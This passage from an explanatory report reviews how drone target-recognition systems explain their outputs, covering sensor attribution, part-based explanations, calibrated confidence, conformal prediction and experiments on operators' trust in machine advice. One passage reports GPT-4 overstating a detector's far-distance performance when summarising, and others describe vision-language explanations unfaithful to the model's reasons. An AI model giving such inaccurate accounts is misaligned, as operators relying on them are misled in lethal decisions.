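To expose the problem, an explanation would have to report the ground's contribution separately from the shadow's, because the shadow shows the vehicle's shape. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, a network given only shadows reached 77%. The explanation should also give the score with the vehicle painted out and with the ground replaced, as in the earlier example of the truck on a dirt road. Engineers need to run these checks on many images and in new terrain, because high accuracy at the original site hides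 the fault.

Surroundings can sometimes be good evidence of what a target is. Water around an object, for example, is a decent reason to call it a ship. Not all surroundings are this informative, and damp grass is a poor reason to call a vehicle a T-72. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (2025) presents a dataset of written reasoning for radar classifications that draws on a target's location and surroundings.

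Operators can also check the radar's viewing angle, which takes no skill at reading the image. In another of Shaya's experiments, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training images were 15° away in depression angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Gaps in the reference library made some errors worse. Shaya trained a network on all 40 vehicle types at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°, then tested it at 60°. It recognised the other ten types 9.0% of the time and mislabelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. When the network had seen no vehicles at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%.

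Shaya suggests comparing the image's angle with that of the nearest library image for each possible class, and passing the case to an analyst when the gap is large. He calls the wrong labels confident, but the experiment recorded the class the network chose, not its score.

### Which camera drove the detection

A thermal infrared camera records heat, so people and running engines stand out at night. If the drone also carries a colour camera, a detector can combine both images and draw one set of boxes around the targets it finds. The boxes don't show which camera supplied the evidence.

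The simplest way to find out is to blank each camera in turn. With two sensors, exact Shapley values need only four runs of the detector: with neither camera, each alone and both. That takes under a second even on a drone that processes five frames a second. Suppose the score is zero with neither camera, and the other runs give these results for three trucks:

| | Colour alone | Infrared alone | Both | Colour's share | Infrared's share |
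|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm truck on a dark road | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.775 |
| Truck clear to both cameras | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Truck faint to both cameras | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The second and third trucks have identical shares, but either camera alone could have found the second, while the third required both. The operator therefore needs the single-camera scores as well as the shares. However, a detector that never trained with a blank input may fail when a camera is blanked simply because the input is unfamiliar.

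*ReSPEC* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead. For each box, the software calculates how strongly the output responds to small changes in each sensor's input and adds up the responses inside the box. On a set of night images, infrared received 0.958 of the credit and the three colour channels together received 0.043. The detector returned 8,380 detections with the colour image suppressed and 8,268 with it included, which supports this result, though both totals include any false detections. Gradients can understate a sensor whose evidence is so clear that small changes to its input barely affect the output. The researchers used the scores to adjust the sensors on a small ground rover and warn that unstable scores could mislead the rover.

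A third method splits the detector's output into one part per sensor. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) first run the network normally and record the ratio of output to input at each activation function. They then fix those ratios and send each sensor's data through separately. Suppose a unit receives 3 from a camera and −1 from a radar and outputs their sum, 2. The ratio is 1, so the camera is credited with 3 and the radar with −1. If the inputs were 1 and −3, the unit would output zero because their sum is negative, and both sensors would be credited with zero.

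To test the method, the researchers replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The radar's part changed almost completely, with a correlation of 0.05 to the original, while the camera's part kept a correlation of 1.00. The 1.00 is weaker evidence than it seems, because fixing the ratios stops the camera's part from responding to new radar data. The tests used cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser), so the method still needs to be tested on infrared.

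Engineers can also look for an imbalance between the cameras during training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Dominance-Aware Optimization for Embodied RGB–Infrared Perception*, measure it by combining the variety of each camera's features with their effect on the detector's error. Calculating that error requires knowing the correct answers, so the measure can't help an operator check a live detection. On one dataset, a detector trained on both cameras worked much better with colour alone than with infrared alone, so the infrared camera was not an equally good second source of evidence for that detector.

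*From transparency to trust* (2026) is the abstract of a doctoral project that addresses the same question for defence. It was presented in July at HHAI, a conference on people working with AI. The project plans are to develop a method for explaining paired infrared and colour detectors, then test whether explanations support trust or lead people to rely on the software too much. The abstract gives no results yet.

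### When only one sensor supports a detection

A second sensor can independently check the first only if it contributes its own evidence. If infrared supplied nearly all the evidence for a box, the operator is in effect relying on one sensor, even though the drone carries two.

Relying on one sensor can also cause misses. *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024) shows a detector missing a firefighter who is plainly visible in colour, because his heat does not reach the thermal camera. Windows and insulating cloth can both block body heat. The detector had learned from datasets in which people nearly always appeared warm.

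A detection from only one sensor isn't necessarily wrong. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared cameras with lidar and found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected by the camera alone, nearly six times the share for trucks. The operator should ask whether the other sensor could have seen the object. An empty colour image taken at midnight is weak evidence that no truck is there. If a truck appears only in infrared at noon, with a clear view, the operator can check the colour image to see whether it may be a patch of sun-warmed ground.

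Software can find such cases by running detectors on each image and matching the boxes. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) does this for colour and short-wave infrared, which mostly records reflected light rather than heat. Three groups of detectors vote on which sensor found more in each pair of images. When one group finds more in colour and another finds more in infrared, the method discards the pair, because it has no correct answers to check them against. An operator should look at those pairs more closely.

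## Naming object parts and giving reasons for doubt

An operator looking at a heat map has to work out what the bright area shows. An explanation by parts puts this into words, such as "tank, because turret, tracks and gun". Stramandinoli and colleagues think this suits people who know vehicles but not neural networks, because they can reason about a list of parts more easily than about pixels. But the list is faithful only if the network used the turret, tracks and gun to classify the object. Engineers usually train a detector on boxes with one label each, so the training data has no separate labels for parts such as turrets.

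### Looking for parts inside a network

Dolph, Tran and Allen (2018) worked at NASA on drones that search woodland for people, and wanted the software to show its human teammates which parts of an object it had recognised. In *Towards Explainability of UAV-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification*, they looked for such parts by putting a photograph of an airliner through Inception, a popular image classifier, and making pictures of what units at different depths responded to.

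The early layers responded to edges and textures. Near the end of the network, the researchers learned almost nothing from plots of the units' raw output. Deconvolution, which traces a unit's response back to the pixels that caused it, was more informative at the same depth. It showed that one unit responded mainly to the right wing, another to the left wing and another to the cockpit.

The researchers had to recognise the wings themselves, though, because the network didn't name them, and automatic part labels were only planned. The pictures also don't show that the wing units caused the "airliner" classification. Testing that would mean switching those units off and seeing whether the score fell.

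Dolph and colleagues also tried DeepDream, which repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen a chosen response. They suggest using it to find mistakes in what a network has learned. If strengthening "airplane" adds runways to the picture, the network has probably learned to treat the runway as part of the aircraft. In their drone images, another network labelled a trailer as a truck, perhaps because both are boxy. If that network had given "cab and wheels" as its reason, an operator could easily have rejected the label, since a trailer has no cab.

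Other methods attach names to a trained network's internal responses. One that Stramandinoli and colleagues review, TCAV, starts with pictures people have chosen, for example 100 with turrets and 100 without. It finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the "tank" score. The result describes how the network treats tanks in general, so an operator can't use it to learn whether the turret mattered in a particular box. TCAV also cannot reveal that the network relies on, say, rutted ground unless somebody has gathered pictures of it. A related method, ACE, finds recurring image segments by itself, but people may not be able to tell what the segments have in common.

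### Models that have to classify through parts

A concept bottleneck model classifies an object by its named parts. One stage of the network scores each named part in the image, and the next predicts the class from those scores alone. The second stage might receive turret 0.9, tracks 0.8 and gun 0.9, for example, but it has no direct access to the ground around the vehicle. An operator who can see that the "gun" is a pole could set its score to zero and check whether the model still predicts "tank".

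That is the theory. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, checked it on CUB, the standard test set for these models, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People had noted each bird's visible attributes, such as a curved beak or a red wing. The researchers compared how well different kinds of attribute information identified the species:

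| Information used to predict the species | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People's notes on each photograph | 37.5% |
| Attribute scores from a network that sees the whole image | 72% |
| Attribute scores from a network that sees only small patches | 43% |

The scores from the whole-image network carried much more information than the attributes they were named after. Some of the extra information may be legitimate, because only one annotator marked each photograph and a yes-or-no label can't record how curved a beak is. But limiting the network to small patches removed most of the extra information, so the "beak" score had evidently been picking up other things in the picture.

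The usual training labels encourage this. Developers normally give every photograph of a species the same attribute list, decided by majority vote. Those lists match the notes on individual photographs only about 82% of the time. If engineers labelled tanks in the same way, every tank picture would be labelled "gun", including pictures where a tree hides the gun. The network could then learn to report a gun whenever it recognised a tank, even if it recognised the tank by the dirt road. Its explanation would wrongly give the gun as the reason for the classification.

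Small patches didn't fully solve the problem. When Saralajew and colleagues used the majority-vote labels, the patch-based network relied on the bird's head to score attributes of its body, wings and tail. In a popular variant called a concept embedding model, covering the relevant part barely changed the attribute's score. That model also used internal information missing from the displayed scores to predict the class.

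These faults also undermine the operator's correction. If the "gun" score carries general evidence for a tank, setting it to zero deletes that evidence too, and the new classification no longer reflects what the operator saw.

Some newer designs tie each name to a place in the picture. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) shows one such design locating 12 parts of a small olive bird against foliage, with "wing" on the folded wing and "tail" on the tail tip. An operator can check a location at a glance, which is an advantage over a list of names alone.

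### Checking a named part

An operator should first look for the part in the raw image, though it may be too small to see from the air. In Ben Hassine's aerial images, a gun barrel 20 cm thick would be four pixels wide at the finest resolution and less than half a pixel at the coarsest. If the software names a barrel that the image is too coarse to show, it probably inferred the barrel from something else.

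The software can then test whether the part mattered. Suppose it scores "gun" at 0.9 and "tank" at 0.92, then blanks out the barrel and runs again:

| After blanking the barrel | Gun score | Tank score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.10 | 0.55 | The model found the barrel and used it. |
| Case B | 0.10 | 0.91 | The model found the barrel but hardly needed it. |
| Case C | 0.85 | 0.90 | The "gun" score comes from something else. |

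In case B, the explanation should not list the gun as a reason, even though the gun is there. Covering a part with a blank patch may itself confuse the network, as in the deletion tests for heat maps. *DisParQ* (2026) describes a model that, instead of painting over pixels, removes one part from its internal description of the object and classifies the object again from the rest. The four parts with the largest effects accounted for between 56% and 100% of the total drop in score, so a short list often covers most of the evidence.

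DisParQ finds object parts without being given their names, so people have to recognise the parts themselves. When people were shown a new image with four marked regions, they picked the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That is a good result for research, but an operator who misidentifies three parts in ten needs another way to check.

Even a correct list of parts may not be enough to identify the class. Bulldozers have tracks, and a self-propelled howitzer has a turret, tracks and a gun, as a tank does. As with heat maps, the operator needs to know what distinguishes the tank from the next most likely class.

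### Sentences about when a detector fails

Words can also describe the conditions in which a detector tends to make mistakes. Alvey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors*, generated such descriptions for a detector that finds people from a low-flying drone. They tested the detector on simulated pictures of a person in a desert, made with a video game engine. Because they controlled the simulation, they knew the distance, camera angle and sun position for every picture.

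Each sentence follows a template with a quantity ("many"), a level of confidence ("low") and one or more conditions ("close"). The software generates every combination. With three quantities, three confidence levels and three conditions that can each take three values or be left out, there are 3 × 3 × 4³ = 576 sentences. With four quantities, four confidence levels and five such conditions with four values each, there are 50,000, so the software has to choose among them.

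It starts by calculating how true each sentence is. "Close" and "low" have no sharp limits, so every picture gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Take "many close detections have low confidence" and four invented pictures:

| Picture | How close | How low the confidence | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
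| Total | 2.0 | | 1.8 |

Dividing 1.8 by 2.0 gives 0.9, so about 90% of the close detections have low confidence. A final function converts that share into a truth score for the word "many". If 90% fully counts as "many", the sentence has a truth score of 1.

Truth alone isn't enough, because a sentence about one picture in 10,000 can be perfectly true. The software therefore also scores focus (how much of the data supports the sentence), simplicity (how few conditions it contains) and relevance to the reader. It combines them as

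value = relevance × truth × [1 + a × focus + b × simplicity] / (1 + a + b),

where *a* and *b* are weights that the user chooses. Alvey and colleagues tried settings for two imaginary readers. A researcher wanted to know about failures and didn't mind long sentences, so both weights were zero. A marketing designer wanted short sentences about successes.

*Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* lists scores for the designer that are consistent with a weight of 3 for both focus and simplicity. The highest-scoring sentence reports many high-confidence detections at far distances and low camera angles. Its relevance was 1, its truth 0.782, its focus 0.08 and its simplicity 0.6, so its overall score is 0.782 × (1 + 0.24 + 1.8) / 7, or 0.34.

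That sentence would mislead an operator. The detector did best at about 53 metres and got worse with distance, and Alvey and colleagues describe its performance at far distances as relatively poor. The sentence ranked first because enough distant detections scored well to count as "many", and because the settings favoured statements about good performance. When the researchers had GPT-4 condense the top ten sentences, it dropped the qualification "many" and credited the detector with "high confidence in detecting objects at far standoff distances".

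The researcher's list has a different weakness. All ten sentences tied for the maximum value, although each had a focus score of 0.014 or less. One combines close range, a medium camera angle, a person seen from the right and a low sun from the right. The list is less useful than the plain finding behind it, which is that the detector did badly at close range and from directly overhead. It probably did badly at close range because its training set contained few close pictures.

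Another 2023 study, *Deep Learning Based Vehicle Detection on Real and Synthetic Aerial Images*, used a decision tree to relate a vehicle detector's hits and errors to properties such as flight altitude and vehicle orientation. The tree sorted the outcomes very accurately but had ten levels of questions, too many for someone watching a screen to follow. Drone software already has the altitude data, so it could run the tree itself and display only the conclusion.

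In 2023, Alvey and colleagues didn't trust language models to do the explaining, so they used GPT-4 only to shorten the text. Language models have improved greatly since, but the team's method of testing one condition at a time has held up best. *AegisBench* (2026) does this for search-and-rescue detectors by degrading clear drone pictures. Its testers chose each detector's threshold on clean pictures and then kept it fixed, as a rescue team would have to. In simulated low light, all three detector designs found nobody on either of two datasets, and the result was similar on real night images, so an operator could usefully be told, "This detector finds nobody in low light."

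### Reasons written by a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and writes text. Given a cropped image of a vehicle and the detector's label "tank", it can write a fluent paragraph about the turret and tracks. But if the model has no access to the detector's workings, that paragraph explains nothing about the detector, like the caption in the earlier example of the truck on a dirt road.

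Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measured how often descriptions that match a picture fail to match the classifier's reasons. Their test works on the classifier's internal summary of the image, a list of numbers *z*. A model that matches text with pictures supplies a direction *v* that makes the summary more like a given description. The influence of the description on class *c* is then

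I = g_c(z + εv) − g_c(z),

where g_c is the score for the class and ε is a small step. If "orange mottled plumage" raises the score for brambling, a kind of finch, the plumage probably supported that classification. If the influence is negative, the description points away from the class it is supposed to explain.

The table shows how often the top-ranked description had a negative influence in two of the tested classifiers. Text-To-Concept and TEXTER are older methods, and FaithTrace is the paper's own method.

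| Method | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | 39.0% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 25.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 4.2% |

For a picture of a brambling on the ground, the older methods produced the descriptions "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". Both matched the picture, but neither explained why the classifier labeled the bird a brambling.

FaithTrace's low figures are less impressive than they look because it selects descriptions by the same influence measure that the table reports. It also picks from a list that two language models write in advance, so it can't give "rutted dirt" as the explanation if that phrase isn't on the list. The older methods' failures are more informative, though they too depend on how well the matching model translates between text and the classifier's numbers.

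*CAuSE* (2025) instead starts the text generator from the classifier's own hidden state, which connects the explanation to the decision. Some of the stated reasons may still be false, so the text needs testing.

If the vision-language model makes the classification itself, its explanation is at least about the model that made the classification, but it may still be wrong. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test such explanations. Their software picks out the visible things an explanation mentions, edits one of them out of the image and asks the model the same question again. It then compares the old and new answers and explanations. On 120 selected examples, they found "substantial faithfulness gaps" in several models.

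To test the explanation "tank, because of the gun", the software might erase the gun from the picture and run the model again. If the output is still "tank, because of the gun", the explanation has failed. If it changes to "tank, because of the turret and tracks", the result is less clear, since any two of the three parts may have been enough. When a second model is explaining a separate detector, the edited picture has to go back through the detector, because otherwise the test only shows what the second model uses.

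*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared eight models on two sets of questions about images. In all 16 comparisons, explanations scored lower for faithfulness when the model wrote them before its answer, even though reasoning written first can shape the answer. Qwen3.5-9B's score, for example, fell from 0.317 to 0.177. These scores rank explanations and don't measure the share that were true. A simpler consistency test gave nearly every model a high score and would have hidden the difference.

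The order in which a model names the parts and the class also matters. *PARTONOMY* (2025) separates the task of finding an object's parts before naming it from the task of naming it first. A model that has already written "tank" may list a gun only because tanks have guns. Asking for the visible parts first, without showing the detector's label, at least removes that prompt. Fluent conversation can create other problems, which a later section discusses with an experiment on operators.

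### Calibrated confidence

An operator may not need a reason for the label as much as a reason to doubt it. The simplest one is a calibrated confidence score. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate the scores, divides the network's raw class scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

Here z_c is the raw score for class *c*, and the sum runs over all the classes. Engineers choose *T* using labelled images kept out of training. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a value below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose a classifier that tests have shown to be generally overconfident gives a vehicle probabilities of 0.695 for truck, 0.282 for tank and 0.023 for bus. With *T* = 2, these become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

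Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so it can't turn a wrong label into a right one. It also applies the same correction everywhere. If the classifier is overconfident about tanks and underconfident about trucks, a single *T* will fix neither properly. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the base-rate problem described earlier, either. Even a well-calibrated 0.55 helps only if people read it correctly, which the next section discusses.

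### Warnings about unfamiliar scenes

A classifier trained without images of snow must still divide its probability among the classes on its list, and it may give one of them a high probability. A separate warning can tell the operator that the scene is unlike the training data. The system can, for example, compare the network's internal summary of the new image with its summaries of known images. If the nearest known image is farther away than it was for, say, 99% of a set of ordinary test images, the screen shows a warning. It could also show the nearest images so that the operator can judge the resemblance.

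Distance alone doesn't show how accurate the classifier is on similar images. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates reliability from the 50 labelled images most similar to the new one. If the classifier was right on only 22 of those 50, an operator has good reason to distrust the new label, whatever its score.

These warnings rely on the network's own summary of the scene. If that summary leaves out the feature that makes the scene unusual, the scene will look familiar, so no warning appears. A warning attached to a box also can't appear when the detector draws no box, as in the low-light tests in *AegisBench*. The system should therefore check the whole frame for conditions such as darkness or blur, and mark the area as unsearched if the detector is known to fail in those conditions.

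### A set of possible classes

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. It needs a trained classifier, some labelled calibration images that the classifier hasn't trained on, and an error rate that the user chooses.

Take 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%. For each image, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A truck that got 0.8 for "truck" has an error score of 0.2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take number

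(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the system keeps every class for a new image with an error score of 0.75 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.25. The probabilities for the vehicle above are 0.55 for truck, 0.35 for tank and 0.10 for bus, so the screen shows "truck or tank".

Taking the 90th score gives the set at least a 90% chance of including the true class, provided the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Its error score is then equally likely to take any place among the 100 scores, and the set includes the true class whenever that score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier will produce large sets.

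A lower error rate also makes the sets larger. For a 5% error rate, the rule takes the 95th score. If that is 0.92, every class with a probability of at least 0.08 stays, and the screen shows "truck, tank or bus". If the software has only those three classes, this list reflects its uncertainty but rules nothing out for the operator.

"Truck or tank" tells the operator what to look for next, such as a turret or a cargo bed. But it doesn't mean that this vehicle has a 90% chance of being one or the other. The 90% is an average over many images, and it can hide large differences between classes. Suppose 90% of the calibration vehicles are trucks and 10% are tanks. The prediction sets might contain the true class for 98% of the trucks and only 18% of the tanks, and the average would still be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage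 doesn't imply coverage for each subgroup.

The guarantee also says nothing about vehicles the detector missed or classes missing from its list.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tests the method on frames from drone videos of seven kinds of event, including fires, floods and traffic collisions. The experiments used only 386 training images and 261 calibration images, and were repeated with 50 random splits. With a small network suited to drones and a 90% target, the sets on average contained the right event 91% of the time and held 1.75 labels. In the worst split, they contained the right event 83% of the time, which is not surprising with only 112 test images. A more cautious way of building the sets reached 95% with 2.48 labels.

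For a picture of a traffic accident in light that resembled a fire, the prediction set was "fire or traffic collision". Pourkamali-Anaraki also found that temperature scaling barely affected coverage and sometimes made the sets larger. The results are encouraging for small amounts of data, but every test image came from the same collection as the calibration images.

### New regions, seasons and disguises

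The guarantee holds only if the new image is in effect another random draw from the calibration pool. Snow, different soil or unfamiliar vehicle models all break that assumption. If real trucks in the snow get a probability of only 0.15 for "truck", the rule drops the correct class, and the screen may show "tank" alone. Deliberate disguise is worse, because it is designed to cause errors, and averages over undisguised vehicles don't account for it.

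Coverage can fall when the mix of vehicles changes, even if each kind looks the same as before. In the example above, the sets contained the true class for 98% of trucks and 18% of tanks. In an area where half the vehicles are tanks, coverage drops from 90% to 58%.

In recent tests on overhead images, coverage varied by location. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) adapts the method to satellite images from five world regions, with 62 classes of land use. Its sets contained the correct label 88.6% of the time overall, close to the 90% target, but less often in Asia and Europe. The typical set had about seven labels, which is far fewer than 62, though an operator could hardly act on a list that long. In a similar experiment, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that calibrating on regions with little data gave better coverage in the worst-served region, but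 larger sets, than calibrating on regions with plenty of data, such as Europe and the Americas.

*Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift* (2026) uses satellite data to estimate air pollution in Africa, with ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. In East Africa they did so only 65.3% of the time, so errors were about three and a half times as common as expected. Recognising vehicles is a different problem, but it relies on the same assumption that failed here. The paper recommends labelling such estimates unreliable and requiring measurements on the ground before anyone acts on them. For a drone, that would mean withholding the 90% figure in unfamiliar terrain and requiring a second sensor or another source.

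Collecting new calibration images can restore the guarantee. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), coverage failed on images from a new source and recovered after recalibration on 1,000 of them. The formula works with 99 images, but the true coverage would typically fall between about 84% and 96%. With 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 88% to 92%. A hospital can ask a specialist to label that many images, but an army would have to establish what 1,000 vehicles in the new region really were, and repeat the work when the season changed or the other side altered its camouflage.

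## How operators respond to labels and advice without reasons

A calibrated score or a warning about unfamiliar snow helps only if the operator responds to it sensibly. Researchers have tested how people respond to a label or recommendation given without a reason. Soldiers using the US Army's new drone software may also receive no reasons.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when the available evidence doesn't warrant it. An operator who attacks a farm truck because the screen says "military truck" makes an error of commission. An operator who overlooks a tank because the software drew no box around it makes an error of omission. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues suggest that people rely too much on a machine because checking takes effort and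 because following the machine spreads the blame if the decision turns out badly.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when the evidence supports that output. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output.

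Following wrong advice isn't always bias. Suppose there are two possible answers, the operator is right with probability *q*, the machine is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right with probability

r(1 − q) / [r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)].

For an operator who is right 72% of the time, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
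|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |

The operator should switch to the machine's answer when the machine is more accurate than they are, and otherwise keep their own. Someone who always follows the 90% accurate machine will be wrong in 22% of disagreements, even though following it is sensible. To call a mistake bias, a researcher has to know how good the advice was and what the operator could have known about it.

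### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people: 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. Each person played 12 rounds as the operator of an armed drone. In each round, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had.

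A robot then gave its opinion, agreeing with the participant in half the rounds and disagreeing in the rest, regardless of the right answer. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
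| Changed their identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification after agreement | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed their decision about firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), approximates this as a fall from 70% to 50%. That fall applies only to the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds it would be about half as large, because people almost never changed an answer the robot had agreed with.

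If the robot contradicted right and wrong answers in their usual proportions, the students' figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it disagreed. They had some sense of which answers were likely to be wrong. The same calculation for the online group gives 70% and 62%. This contradicts the researchers' finding that people in both experiments were less likely to change right answers, so the assumption about proportions probably fails for that group.

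The robot also did harm when it agreed with participants. Their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An operator with unwarranted confidence may stop checking.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers after 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Of the robots, the text-box machine is the most similar to a label on a drone operator's screen.

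It's less clear that these people were unreasonable. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but also that it could process this kind of image, and remembering a symbol is easy for a computer. The online participants rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. That would have been hard, because their average confidence before the advice was only about 55 out of 100. People who thought they were right 55% of the time would expect even a perfect robot to disagree in five or six rounds out of 12, and this one disagreed in six.

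The experiments therefore give good evidence that people defer to a machine of unknown quality when they can no longer look at the evidence themselves. They don't show what people do when they know the machine is bad. The task was a memory test, and the researchers did not intend it to resemble military target identification.

### Labels in filmed shooting decisions

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues got a very different result when they tested cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The study did not involve a drone. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while playing a gunner who operated a weapon by remote control from 500 metres away. In half the clips, a person appeared and produced a rifle or a camera, and in the other half, a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon and hold fire otherwise. Some clips had correct or incorrect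 text labels like those of recognition software.

The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
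| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The published text assigns these figures to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average to the overall accuracy for all clips, so they probably cover both kinds.)

A result of "no significant effect" does not rule out a fairly large one. Each figure for the blurred footage rests on only about 108 decisions, so labels could have raised or lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points without the experiment reliably detecting it.

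Ignoring the labels was also reasonable, because about half were wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting any of the labels after noticing the first mistake. The correct labels could have helped them, since they often mistook the unusually shaped camera for a weapon.

How often they did so is unclear, because the paper's text conflicts with its statistical results. For the clear footage, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot, and conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. But their statistical model gives a 68% chance that a cadet would shoot a person in military clothing who was holding a camera when the label was incorrect. In blurred footage, the chance was 80%. Cadets who shot unarmed people that often could not have correctly held fire 96.1% of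 the time.

The caption of the chart behind these percentages offers a way out, because it describes them as divided by the participant's decision. On that reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct, and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were correct. The arithmetic supports this. If half the clips showed weapons, the version in the text would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%, but the researchers report 77.6%. The other reading produces 77.6% if cadets fired in 68% of clips, which works out as follows:

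| Clear footage, per 100 clips | Fired | Held fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or gun | 47 | 1 | 48 |
| Camera or phone | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The totals are close to the expected half with weapons and half without. The cadets would have shot nearly every armed person and about 40% of the unarmed ones. The statistical model also gives about 40% when averaged over cameras and phones. So the experiment is poor evidence that soldiers hesitate to fire, and a display designed on that assumption could make false alarms more dangerous.

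The cadets stayed confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, so asking them how sure they felt would have caught few of their mistakes.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers handle advice better than civilians do. They compared 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In some rounds, the researchers hid one of these three features completely.

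After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The advice was right or wrong at random. The message described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Kahn and colleagues call these the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions, although the wording describes the adviser's general record and gives no score for the particular aircraft.

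| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(A summary table elsewhere in the paper has people changing their answers about twice as often, with a similar gap between the groups.)

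Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the tested adviser as for the untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

The last two rows cover the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The percentages appear to be shares of all those rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's changed to follow it, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' odds of changing to a wrong answer this way were about 0.39 times the public's (95% range roughly 0.19 to 0.81).

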